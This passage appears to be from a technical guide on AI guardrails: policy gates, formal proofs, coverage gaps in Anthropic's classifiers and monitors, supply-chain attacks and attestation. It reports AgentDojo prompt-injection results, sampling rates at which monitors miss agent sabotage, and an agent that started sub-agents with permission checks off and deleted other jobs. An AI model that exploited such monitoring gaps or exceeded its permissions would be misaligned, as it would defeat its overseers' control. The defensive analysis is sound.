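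A second set of rules can also repeat the mistakes of the first. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, and NOMOS generated a rule that refused every call to the tool that changes flights. But the policy lets these passengers upgrade their cabin if the flights stay the same. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets couldn't expose it. The researchers found it when they had another language model judge individual refusals and then checked its answers against the records.

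The gate disrupted legitimate work most in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in content the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings. The table compares results without and with the gate.

| Setting | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
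| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In most cases, the gate allows actions only on people, accounts and links that the user named. This works badly for messaging, where users often need to open a link that a colleague posted, because the gate can't distinguish that link from an attacker's. In banking, the gate blocked payment of a real bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A refund gate should block fewer legitimate actions, because it can take the destination from the order's payment record. The falls in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance.

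The benchmark counted no successful attacks in banking, although in 8 of 288 attack trials the agent made a payment specified in the attacker's text. Each payment went to someone the user had paid before, and the written policy allowed it.

### Proved code with unproved inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses formal proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python, along with conditions that state what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterward. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets these conditions. If the proof fails, Nagini returns an error and the model tries again.

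When the gate runs, a language model extracts the function's arguments, such as an amount and an account, from the agent's text. If that model reads $600 as $60, the proved function will apply its rule correctly to the wrong amount and approve it. The model is therefore in the TCB of any guarantee the function enforces. The shop's gate avoids this because its action parser is ordinary code.

Miculicich and colleagues also say that the proof is only as good as the conditions, which a language model writes and the user must check. On a test of which web actions different users may take, VeriGuard was correct in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, so proved code was still wrong in about 3% to 5%. On another benchmark, attack success had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the proof step, so the results give no evidence that the proof made the agent safer, though the proof could matter for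 cases the benchmark doesn't contain.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use language models to check an agent's actions. The agent must propose each action as a structured record, which fixed code translates into logic. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then decides whether the action is compatible with the current state and the written rules.

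In one example, the daily transfer limit is 500. The system stores the total sent so far, so splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't help. When the next transfer would bring the total to 501, the conditions contradict each other and the guard blocks it. In a small set of scenarios, the guard stopped every attack without refusing any legitimate action, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

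Wu and colleagues prove that the system never enters a state that breaks a written rule. Their proof considers one action at a time. The system starts in an allowed state, a blocked action changes nothing, and an approved action leads to another allowed state. The last step assumes that the real action does what the record describes and nothing else, so the theorem doesn't cover a faulty tool adapter. They acknowledge that this proves compliance with the written rules, not safety, and that an agent could exploit the gap left by any rule the policy writers forgot.

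Other gates use Cedar, a language for writing access policies. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model writes the Cedar rules, and ordinary code checks their syntax, their use of the available tools and data, and whether they contradict one another. A rule can pass all three checks and still be an incorrect translation of the policy.

*AutoCedar* (2026) suggests how often that happens. Its system derives a formal target from documents that people have reviewed, then has a language model write a policy to meet it. When given the targets in a benchmark of 221 tasks, it met every one. In a separate test of 200 cases that started from written requirements, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 11% of its policies were wrong, even though the system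 can reliably meet a target once it has one.

### Solvers and proof kernels

A gate that calls a solver has to trust the solver's answer. Wu and colleagues use Z3, a widely used solver, and include it in their TCB. They approve an action if Z3 finds any values that make the action and the rules true together. This is safe when the record fixes every value. But if a bug in the translation drops the refund amount, the solver can choose $1, which fits the limit. The gate then approves the refund, and the adapter pays whatever amount the record contains. It is safer to check whether the action could break a rule and approve it only if the solver proves that it can't. A solver can also time out or return "unknown", and the gate should treat both as refusals.

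With the safer question, approval depends on the solver being right that no violation exists. A few lines of code can check an example of a violation by substituting its values into the rules. Checking that no example exists is much harder, and a bug in the solver's search could make it miss one. Some solvers can write out a proof that none exists, which a smaller program can then check.

Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL, which the seL4 team used for most of its work, have a better defense against this kind of bug. Only a small core of the program, the kernel, can create a theorem. It applies a few basic rules of logic, such as concluding *B* from "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*". The much larger part that searches for proofs has to submit every step to the kernel. If a bug in the search code produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it, and the proof fails instead of producing a false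 theorem.

Checking the proof separately keeps the search code and the proof's author, whether a person or a language model, out of the TCB. Lampson and colleagues used the same division when they let untrusted machines gather evidence for a short algorithm to check. A small separate program can also recheck Isabelle/HOL proofs. The seL4 team considers a mistake in proof checking very unlikely, but it used Z3 and another solver to connect the C code to the compiled kernel and says these solvers don't give the same level of assurance.

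A kernel checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one.

### A refund rule that is proved and still wrong

Suppose the gate uses *T* for an order's total, *R* for the amount already refunded and *a* for the proposed refund. It approves the refund if

*a* > 0 and *R* + *a* ≤ *T*

and then adds *a* to *R*. The shop wants to prove that *R* never exceeds *T*. A new order has *R* = 0, and *T* is never negative, so the claim is true at the start. A refusal leaves *R* unchanged. An approval changes it to *R* + *a*, which the rule has just checked is no more than *T*. The claim therefore remains true after any number of requests, and a proof assistant would accept this argument easily.

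Suppose the kettle's price was $60, but the customer paid $45 after using a $15 coupon. The database field that the gate reads as *T* contains the total before discounts. The customer asks for $60, the gate approves it, and *R* equals *T*, as the theorem allows. The customer receives $15 more than they paid, which breaks the shop's promise.

Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof couldn't have revealed the mistake because *T* is only a symbol in the logic. Only the programmer's understanding of the database connects *T* to the money the customer paid. Boundary tests at $60.00 and $60.01 would also pass if the tester took the $60 from the same field.

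The shop could find this kind of error by asking someone in accounting to work out the largest correct refund for each of a few dozen past orders, without looking at the gate's rule. The sample should include coupons, gift cards, partly canceled orders and refunds that staff made by phone. The shop can then compare these answers with the gate's. In this case the fix is to set *T* to the amount the payment company collected.

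### Whether a proof is worth having

Defenders of formal proofs can accept all of this and still reply that a proof leaves fewer places for doubt. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier paper by Herley and van Oorschot, which says that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". They also quote Klein's explanation that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so reviewers can concentrate on what is left.

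The study by Fonseca and colleagues supports this reply. The bugs they found were mostly in interface code, specifications and supporting tools, which typically total a few hundred lines. Their toolkit could find most of them because it didn't have to test the verified parts. An auditor with only a week would likewise know to focus on the unverified parts.

But someone has to do that audit, and it can be hard. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. Customers who hear that a product is "proved secure" are unlikely to read the assumptions. Proofs can also restrict how a system is used. seL4's proof about information leaks holds only if operators turn off the normal way that devices notify programs, which many can't do. And changing one line of code can invalidate a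 large part of a proof.

A proof is more useful to the shop the more code it saves people from having to check. The seL4 proof covers thousands of lines that few people could review with confidence. The gate's rule takes a minute to read, so a proof would remove only a small doubt, and the shop would still have to check the coupon problem, the database and the adapter. Proving such a simple rule would take little work, but the shop shouldn't do it before the accountant's review.

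If a shop has 60 rules about discounts, gift cards and exceptions, nobody can check every combination by reading. Yu and colleagues give an example in which two rules each pass NOMOS's checks but together block everything, because each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Formal analysis of the full set could find such conflicts and show whether any combination of exceptions allows a refund above the limit.

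## Deployment: which traffic the guard covers and who can change it

A gate with a proved rule can't block a refund request that never reaches it, and a classifier can't block a message sent straight to the main model. Whether the guard runs on every route depends on settings, account types and the people who can change either. One well-documented failure of this kind lasted eleven months at Anthropic, even though the company had tested the guard itself extensively.

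### Eleven months without a guard

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models protected by classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, discloses that until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where people working for outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers.

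About 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted them, but many had no screening that could have stopped even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's analysis, individuals or small groups with limited resources. According to a footnote in the report, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor. A job in red-teaming, trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it, would have been enough.

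The cause was a flag, a setting that changes how software handles a request, which Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and the record of messages that the classifiers would have flagged. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that such messages therefore never reached a reviewer. Anyone who checked the classifiers' log would have found nothing from these platforms, just as if all their traffic had been innocent.

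By Anderson's rule about suspended checks, the flag added about 50,000 people whom Anthropic hadn't vetted to the TCB.

Anthropic's 2025 report on these safeguards analyzed their effectiveness through red-teaming, automated evaluations and Anthropic's response to newly discovered ways past them. Such tests measure how well a classifier works when it runs, so they were unlikely to reveal traffic on which it didn't run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) now sees a good chance that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers avoided being screened rather than found a way through the screening.

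### What the later review could establish

Anthropic still had transcripts from the platforms, so it could look back. It gave every message that a person had sent during those months to Claude Sonnet 5, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
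- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, it reasons, meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

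This is much better evidence than an absence of complaints, since a model read everything people wrote. It still depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, because staff would never have seen those. The random sample is also small. If four of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time.

The conversations were short, but that is less reassuring because the average person had thousands of exchanges. A review that judged one conversation at a time could miss a harmful project spread over many short ones. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models because some harmful projects consist of requests that each look harmless.

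The published outside review doesn't settle these doubts, because it covered a different part of the report and relied only on Anthropic's own text (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the whole report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so.

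### February's rating, corrected

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the company's protections. At the time, the flag was exempting tens of thousands of people without that vetting.

The August report states that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changes the February rating to low. The review's finding of no misuse is compatible with this change, because the rating covers what could have happened while the gap was open. The labels have no strict definitions, as thezvi points out, so the correction shows the direction of the change but not its size.

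Anthropic also concludes more broadly that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound because the long delay is evidence that the company's checks were weaker than it thought, and other controls rely on the same checks. Suppose the company had believed that its checks had a 90% chance of finding such a gap in any given month. If that were true, it would be almost impossible for a gap to go unnoticed for eleven months. If the real chance was 30%, this would happen about 2% of the time, which is unlikely but believable.

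Other incidents support this conclusion. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed until staff investigated worrying behavior in a recent model. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Almost all of that time passed before Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes.

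### Coverage multiplied by catch rate

If a guard examines a share *c* of harmful messages and stops a share *r* of those it examines, it stops *c* × *r* of them overall. A guard that stops 95% of what it sees, on 98% of traffic, stops

0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

The guard examines but misses 4.9 percentage points of the remaining 6.9%, and the other 2 never reach it. A classifier that caught 99% would raise the total to 97.0%, while extending the old one to all traffic would raise it only to 95%. On these figures, the shop should spend its money on the classifier.

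But the calculation assumes that harmful messages use the same routes as ordinary ones. Against someone who can choose the uncovered route, the guard stops nothing, however good the classifier is. If a share *q* of harmful messages comes from people who know about that route and can use it, while the rest are spread like ordinary traffic, the guard stops

(1 − *q*) × 93.1%

With *q* at 10%, that is about 84%, and with *q* at 50%, about 47%. At 50%, the better classifier would add less than two percentage points, whereas closing the uncovered route would raise the total to 95%. Closing the route becomes the better choice once *q* passes about 2%.

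A guard that skips a random 2% of messages is less dangerous than one that always skips the same 2%. Skipping might be random in software that lets messages through during brief overloads. An attacker can't predict which messages will be skipped, but can keep trying. If the guard misses 5% of the harmful messages it checks, the chance of getting at least one through in ten independent tries is about 51% with the random gap and 40% without it. The gap is no longer random if the attacker can cause the overload.

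A coverage figure also depends on what the organization counts. The 133 million exchanges may have been a small fraction of everything Anthropic's models processed, so a dashboard showing the share of traffic covered could have shown high coverage throughout. To judge what an adversary could do, it is more useful to know how many people can reach an uncovered route and who vetted them.

### Guards that read only a sample

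Some guards leave gaps deliberately. Besides blocking classifiers, Anthropic uses offline monitors that review its own employees' use of models afterward, looking for signs that an AI agent is deceiving users, sabotaging work or avoiding oversight. Reading everything would be expensive, so the monitors read different shares of different traffic. ai.rud.is and thezvi both give the rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
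|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

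Anything that the output-only monitor flags also goes to the other monitor. If sampling is random at rate *c* and the monitor recognizes every bad action it reads, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad actions is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*. For ten bad actions, that chance is 94% at a 25% sampling rate and 2% at a 0.2% rate. At the lower rate, it takes about 350 bad actions to reach a 50% chance. Sampling can therefore catch repeated bad actions but probably not a single serious one. It would be no use for enforcing the shop's refund limit, which one payment can break.

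The real chances are lower because the monitors also make mistakes. A second stage removes false alarms, leaving about 50 cases a week for people to read, but in two instances it also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI could in principle predict some of the uncovered traffic, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. thezvi recommends examining a small random share of all traffic so that no type is certain to escape inspection. This takes few resources, and the shop should also sample the traffic it has exempted from its classifier.

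An incident at Anthropic shows how a task can end up unmonitored without anyone deciding that it should. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitors didn't cover those agents either. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

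Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks after the risk report, says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Flags, thresholds and prompts

A guard's settings are trusted inputs, and people change them far more often than they change the guard's code. The flag at Anthropic had two design faults that the shop can avoid. It controlled both blocking and logging, so removing the protection also removed the evidence. Blocking and logging should be separate settings, and an exemption from blocking should normally increase logging. The flag also described its intended users rather than its effect. An engineer setting up a platform for outside contractors is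 more likely to question "turn off the biological classifiers" than "internal use".

Exemptions should also follow the principle of fail-safe defaults. The guard should run unless the account is on a short list of exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. The guard then checks any request with a missing or unrecognized setting.

Shops tend to raise the threshold over time, because customers complain about blocked emails but not about manipulative ones that got through. After a year of small, reasonable adjustments, the classifier may miss many more harmful emails than it did when first tested, so the shop should retest it after even a small change.

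A system prompt is just as easy to change. Early on May 14, 2025, someone altered the prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used for its replies on X. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and users noticed the same day. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

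xAI already had a rule requiring review, but its software evidently let someone change the prompt without following it. The system that loads prompts should refuse any version without a recorded approval. Users caught this change quickly because the replies were public and bizarre. If someone deleted one sentence from the shop's prompt, telling the agent not to promise refunds before the gate approves them, the agent would still write polite, relevant emails. The shop might learn about the change only when customers asked where their money was.

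### Packages and updates

Outside suppliers can also change a guard, because the shop installs their updates. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-management product, while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates as usual and distributed them from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The security company FireEye discovered the code that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. The signatures were valid, since they prove only that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody changed it after signing.

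The attack on xz, a compression library found in most Linux distributions, came from a maintainer who had contributed to the project for more than two years and had legitimate authority to publish releases. In early 2024, this maintainer released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of some machines through their remote login service. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the downloadable release files but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks after the first infected release because logins on a test machine took roughly half a second longer than usual. Most stable distributions hadn't adopted the infected versions yet.

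Routine checks on releases didn't raise the alarm in either case. FireEye was investigating a different symptom, and Freund was looking into slow logins. The xz backdoor might have stayed hidden for much longer if it had been faster.

Many teams pin their packages, which means recording exactly which version to install so that a new release can't arrive unexpectedly. This works only if the installer checks that it received the right code. In September 2026, four coding agents were found not to verify the pinned versions of their plugins. A version number alone is also weak protection, because whoever controls the source may be able to attach it to different code. Pinning a digest avoids this.

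### Listing every route and testing it

The shop should start its list of routes from the main model. It should list every credential that can call the model and every server that holds the weights, then find out which programs and people use each one. If it starts from its products instead, it will probably miss routes such as an old test page.

The list also has to distinguish types of account. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broad classifier coverage, while Mythos 5 has less and is available by invitation only. A test of Fable 5 wouldn't show which guards apply to a Mythos 5 user.

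Comparing the provider's bill with the guard's log can reveal routes to the main model that nobody listed. If the provider bills the shop for 10,150 calls on a day when the guard logged 10,000 messages, the shop has 150 calls to explain. Some may be legitimate repeats, but each should match an entry in the guard's log.

Next, someone should send a harmless test message along every route. Antivirus companies have long used this method with the EICAR test file, which their products detect as a virus even though it does nothing. The shop can use a made-up message that its guard should always block. The guard model itself has to recognize the message, because if a separate rule looks for the exact text, the test could pass while the model isn't running.

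A first round of tests might produce results like these invented ones:

| Route to the main model | Who can use it | Test message blocked? | Attempt logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Emails retried after an outage | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Page where contractors rate replies | 12 contractors | No | No |
| Staff test console | 5 employees | No, intentionally | Yes |
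| Direct calls with the provider's key | Anyone with the key | No | Only by the provider |

The retry route is the most urgent because its replies go to customers. Replies on the contractors' page and the test console don't, so they can't break the shop's promise about harmful text. Anthropic's broader promise was meant to keep dangerous information from everyone, including contractors, so a rating page like this one was a serious gap. For the refund limit, the shop should instead list every route to the payment company and use that company's test system to attempt a refund one cent over the limit on each route.

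Testers need to use the same kinds of account as real users. At Anthropic, a test from an ordinary customer account would have passed throughout the eleven months, because the flag affected only the feedback platforms.

One test message per route is enough to find a guard that is switched off, but finding intermittent faults takes more. In the routing error that Anthropic described in its 2025 postmortem, about 0.8% of requests to one model initially went to the wrong servers. A tester would have needed about 370 requests to have a 95% chance of hitting that fault at least once. A few test messages an hour would reach that number within days.

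The shop should expect to find problems. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, reviewed them, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults that included misconfiguration. It now also wants outside testers to verify a sandbox's configuration before every evaluation that uses a model with reduced safeguards. It introduced this rule after a third party's misconfigured environment left models connected to the internet, a problem it discovered only because a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look.

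### Alarms on silence

Besides alarms for bad log entries, the shop needs one that goes off when its classifier stops flagging emails. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier flags about 118 emails a day, or about five an hour, including the honest ones it blocks by mistake. If flags arrive independently, the chance of none in a period when the shop expects λ of them is e^(−λ). An hour with no flags therefore has a probability of 0.7%, so an alarm set at one hour would go off falsely about once a week. Three hours with no flags have a probability below one in a million. The shop could safely set the alarm at three hours during the day, but it would have to allow for quiet nights.

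Anthropic's review suggests that this method could have worked on its feedback platforms. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts over eleven months, or about 109 a month. Even if the blocking classifiers would have flagged only a tenth as many, the chance of a month with no flags would have been about one in 50,000. Red-teaming probably came in bursts, which makes such months more likely than that, but eleven in a row should still have been noticeable.

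A day without flags is harder to interpret on small routes. A route with 1% of the shop's email would produce about one flag a day, so nearly a third of days would have no flags even if the guard were working. On these routes, the shop should rely on its test messages and raise an alarm if an expected block is missing from the log.

The alarm has to run outside the guard and have its own settings, because the flag that turns off the guard might otherwise turn off the alarm too. People also have to take its warnings seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

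### Changes that need two people

The shop should require two people to approve any change that weakens the guard, such as a new exemption, a higher threshold or a higher refund limit. One person can be enough to make it stricter. If an employee sees an attack at 3 a.m. and sets the refund limit to zero, the worst result is some delayed refunds. It isn't obvious whether a change to a prompt makes the guard stricter or weaker, so every prompt change should need two people.

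Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to model weights. Extending this rule to exemptions is sensible, but it might not have prevented the gap, because a second engineer could easily have approved a harmless-sounding flag for internal use. An expiry date would have been more useful. If the exemption had lapsed every 90 days, someone would have had to justify renewing it about three times during those eleven months, and might have asked who was using it.

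The shop also needs a way to make urgent changes when only one person is available. The software can let that person make the change, immediately notify several others, and reverse the change after a few hours unless someone else approves it. Without this procedure, staff are likely to share passwords, and the record will then show approvals from two people when one person gave both.

### Verifying a release on arrival

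For every update to the guard, its serving software or its libraries, the shop can take these steps:

1. Check the publisher's signature with a key obtained earlier, not one that comes with the update.
2. Compute the file's digest and compare it with the digest of the version that the shop reviewed and tested.
3. Refuse any version older than the current one unless two people approve it. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.
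4. Install the update on a server that handles no customer traffic, and repeat the route tests there.
5. Check the digest again whenever the program starts, in case someone has replaced the file since installation.

The last check is only as reliable as the machine that performs it, a problem that attestation tries to solve.

These steps would catch a file altered after release, but an infected Orion update would probably have passed all five. Independent rebuilding could have exposed it. For xz, comparing the release files with the public repository would have revealed an unexplained difference, though such differences were common enough that people tended to ignore them.

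Waiting a few weeks before installing new releases gives other users time to find problems. This delay would probably have protected an organization from the xz backdoor but not from the SolarWinds compromise, which went undetected for about nine months. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, so the organization should install urgent security fixes without the delay.

Since some malicious updates will pass every check, the shop should also limit what a compromised guard server can do. The server only needs to contact the shop's own software, so the shop can block all its other outbound traffic. In 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The same rule would have stopped the Orion backdoor from contacting its operators over the internet, which it had to do before they could send it commands.

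## Checking from outside that the guard ran

The company running the guard can inspect its own servers, but a customer or regulator usually has only the company's word that the guard processed a particular message. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which presents a method for turning governance rules into runtime checks, asks whether a third party could later determine "whether the declared guardrail actually executed". Remote attestation is one way to provide evidence. A machine's hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the statement.

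### How remote attestation works

A program can't prove on its own that it is unmodified, because a tampered guard could report the digest of the original. Attestation therefore needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system and its administrators can't read or change what runs there. Engineers often call it an enclave.

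Suppose the shop runs its guard on replies in an enclave on AWS's Nitro system, and a regulator posing as a customer wants to check one reply:

1. The shop packs the guard's software into an image file. When the enclave starts, the platform computes digests of what it loads, called measurements. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate ones for the whole image, the Linux kernel with its start-up files, and the application.
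2. The regulator sends a message *x* with a nonce *n*, a random number nobody could have predicted.
3. After the guard approves a reply *r*, the program in the enclave computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*, *n*) and passes it to the platform.
4. The platform signs *d* and the measurements together, using a key that the shop can't extract.
5. The regulator checks that the signature traces back to AWS, that the measurements match the published values for the guard, and that *d* matches the message, reply and nonce.

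The nonce stops the shop from reusing an old document. But *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, warns that the signed facts may be older than the signature. Here the measurements date from when the enclave started, so they don't cover a settings file that the guard read afterwards.

A published measurement, like any digest, can't show that the program is a good one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". Somebody still has to read the source and confirm, with a reproducible build, that it produces the published measurement.

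### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent whose developer claims to use a guard but may have skipped or misconfigured it. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, so users can't inspect everything.

The solution splits the software into an open-source wrapper program and the developer's private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail code and its configuration, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The platform measures the wrapper before the agent loads, so the measurement reveals nothing about the agent. For each response, the wrapper can request a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the user's input and the response.

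The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One guardrail used Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, to screen messages for harmful content. The other used Loki, which picks out factual claims in a response and searches the web to check them. The table shows average times.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
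| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the harmful-content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Signing a document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. These delays wouldn't matter to a shop that answers by email.

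The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. The difference is only about $1,600 a year. The shop would probably spend more on staff time to publish reproducible builds and help outsiders verify them.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. The results show that they implemented the checks correctly, but the experiment didn't cover ways of misleading users that leave the code and the document intact.

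### What the proof leaves open

The researchers warn that proving a guardrail ran doesn't prove safety. A valid document could accompany any mistake the guardrail made. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of those it flagged were safe. Loki missed 19% of the false responses.

Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can test responses against a copy until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting genuine proofs that the guardrail ran.

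They also warn that a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the guard. The agent runs unmeasured in the same enclave, so if it could execute commands there, it might alter the guard. They suggest letting developers add only instructions to the agent, not programs. They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the wider community considers best practice, since most users can't judge a guardrail themselves.

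Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave in the experiments. This is another gap, which the researchers leave to each verifier's judgment. The wrapper sent text to the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted elsewhere. The signed evidence therefore shows that the wrapper asked for a verdict, but not which weights produced it. OpenRouter and the company hosting the guard model are both in the TCB for the claim that Llama Guard 3 checked the response.

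Xie and colleagues address part of this problem with AEGIS, which moves such a router's message-handling code into an enclave. That code is 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds to each request. AEGIS can show that the router passed on the text unchanged, but it assumes that the model provider is honest. The shop could avoid both dependencies by running a small guard model inside its own enclave and including the weights in the measurement.

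The chat version of Proof-of-Guardrail also leaves the user's input out of the signed data, so a document for the reply "Yes, that's safe" would be valid whatever the user had asked. In the paper's sample conversation, the agent writes "tee_verified: true" under its advice, but a model can write those words without any attestation, so the user has to run the check with software that the developer doesn't control. The signed text in the sample also begins differently from the advice above it. That may be an editing slip, but a real user should reject a document with such a mismatch.

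### Private Cloud Compute and attested audits

Proof-of-Guardrail gives users evidence after the agent has responded. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too large for a phone, requires evidence before the user's device sends a request. Apple says the device encrypts each request so that only servers with approved measurements can read it. If no server passes the check, the device doesn't send the data.

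The approved measurements are in a public, append-only log, and Apple can't remove a release from it without detection. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them or once relevant updates are available, whichever comes first. A device may therefore use software that no outside researcher has examined yet. A shop could log its guard's releases in the same way.

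Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to keep users' data private, even from Apple, so its attestation evidence doesn't show whether a guard checked a response. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of the design, objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the signing keys. In 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google Cloud, using a combination of security features from NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Users of those servers have to trust more companies, but Apple should find it harder to forge the evidence alone.

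Neither system measures how good a model is. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do that when the model's owner won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Each side encrypts its secret and sends it to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a document that links the score to digests of the model, the test code and the questions. This document goes into a public log. Later, another enclave loads the model and confirms that its digest matches. With each response, it signs a document that links the response to the prompt, the model and the score.

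This could show a customer that the shop's guard ran on a reply with the same weights that missed 10% of harmful messages in a named test. It wouldn't show whether the guard classified that reply correctly.

The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no GPUs. In an enclave, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPU support to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

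The owner can have an enclave quantize the model, then audit the smaller version and deploy the original. The signed record proves that the smaller version came from the original, but quantization can change many individual decisions, as the tests of reward models showed, so the owner should audit the version that it deploys.

### What joins the TCB

Without attestation, a customer who believes that the guard ran depends on the shop's word and on everyone who administers its servers. Attestation removes that dependence for whatever the measurement covers. The guard's own code stays in the TCB, and several new parts join it:

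| New part | A failure that would make the evidence false |
|---|---|
| Chip maker or cloud platform | A design flaw lets the operator alter the guard while it runs. |
| Firmware | It reports the approved measurement for a different program. |
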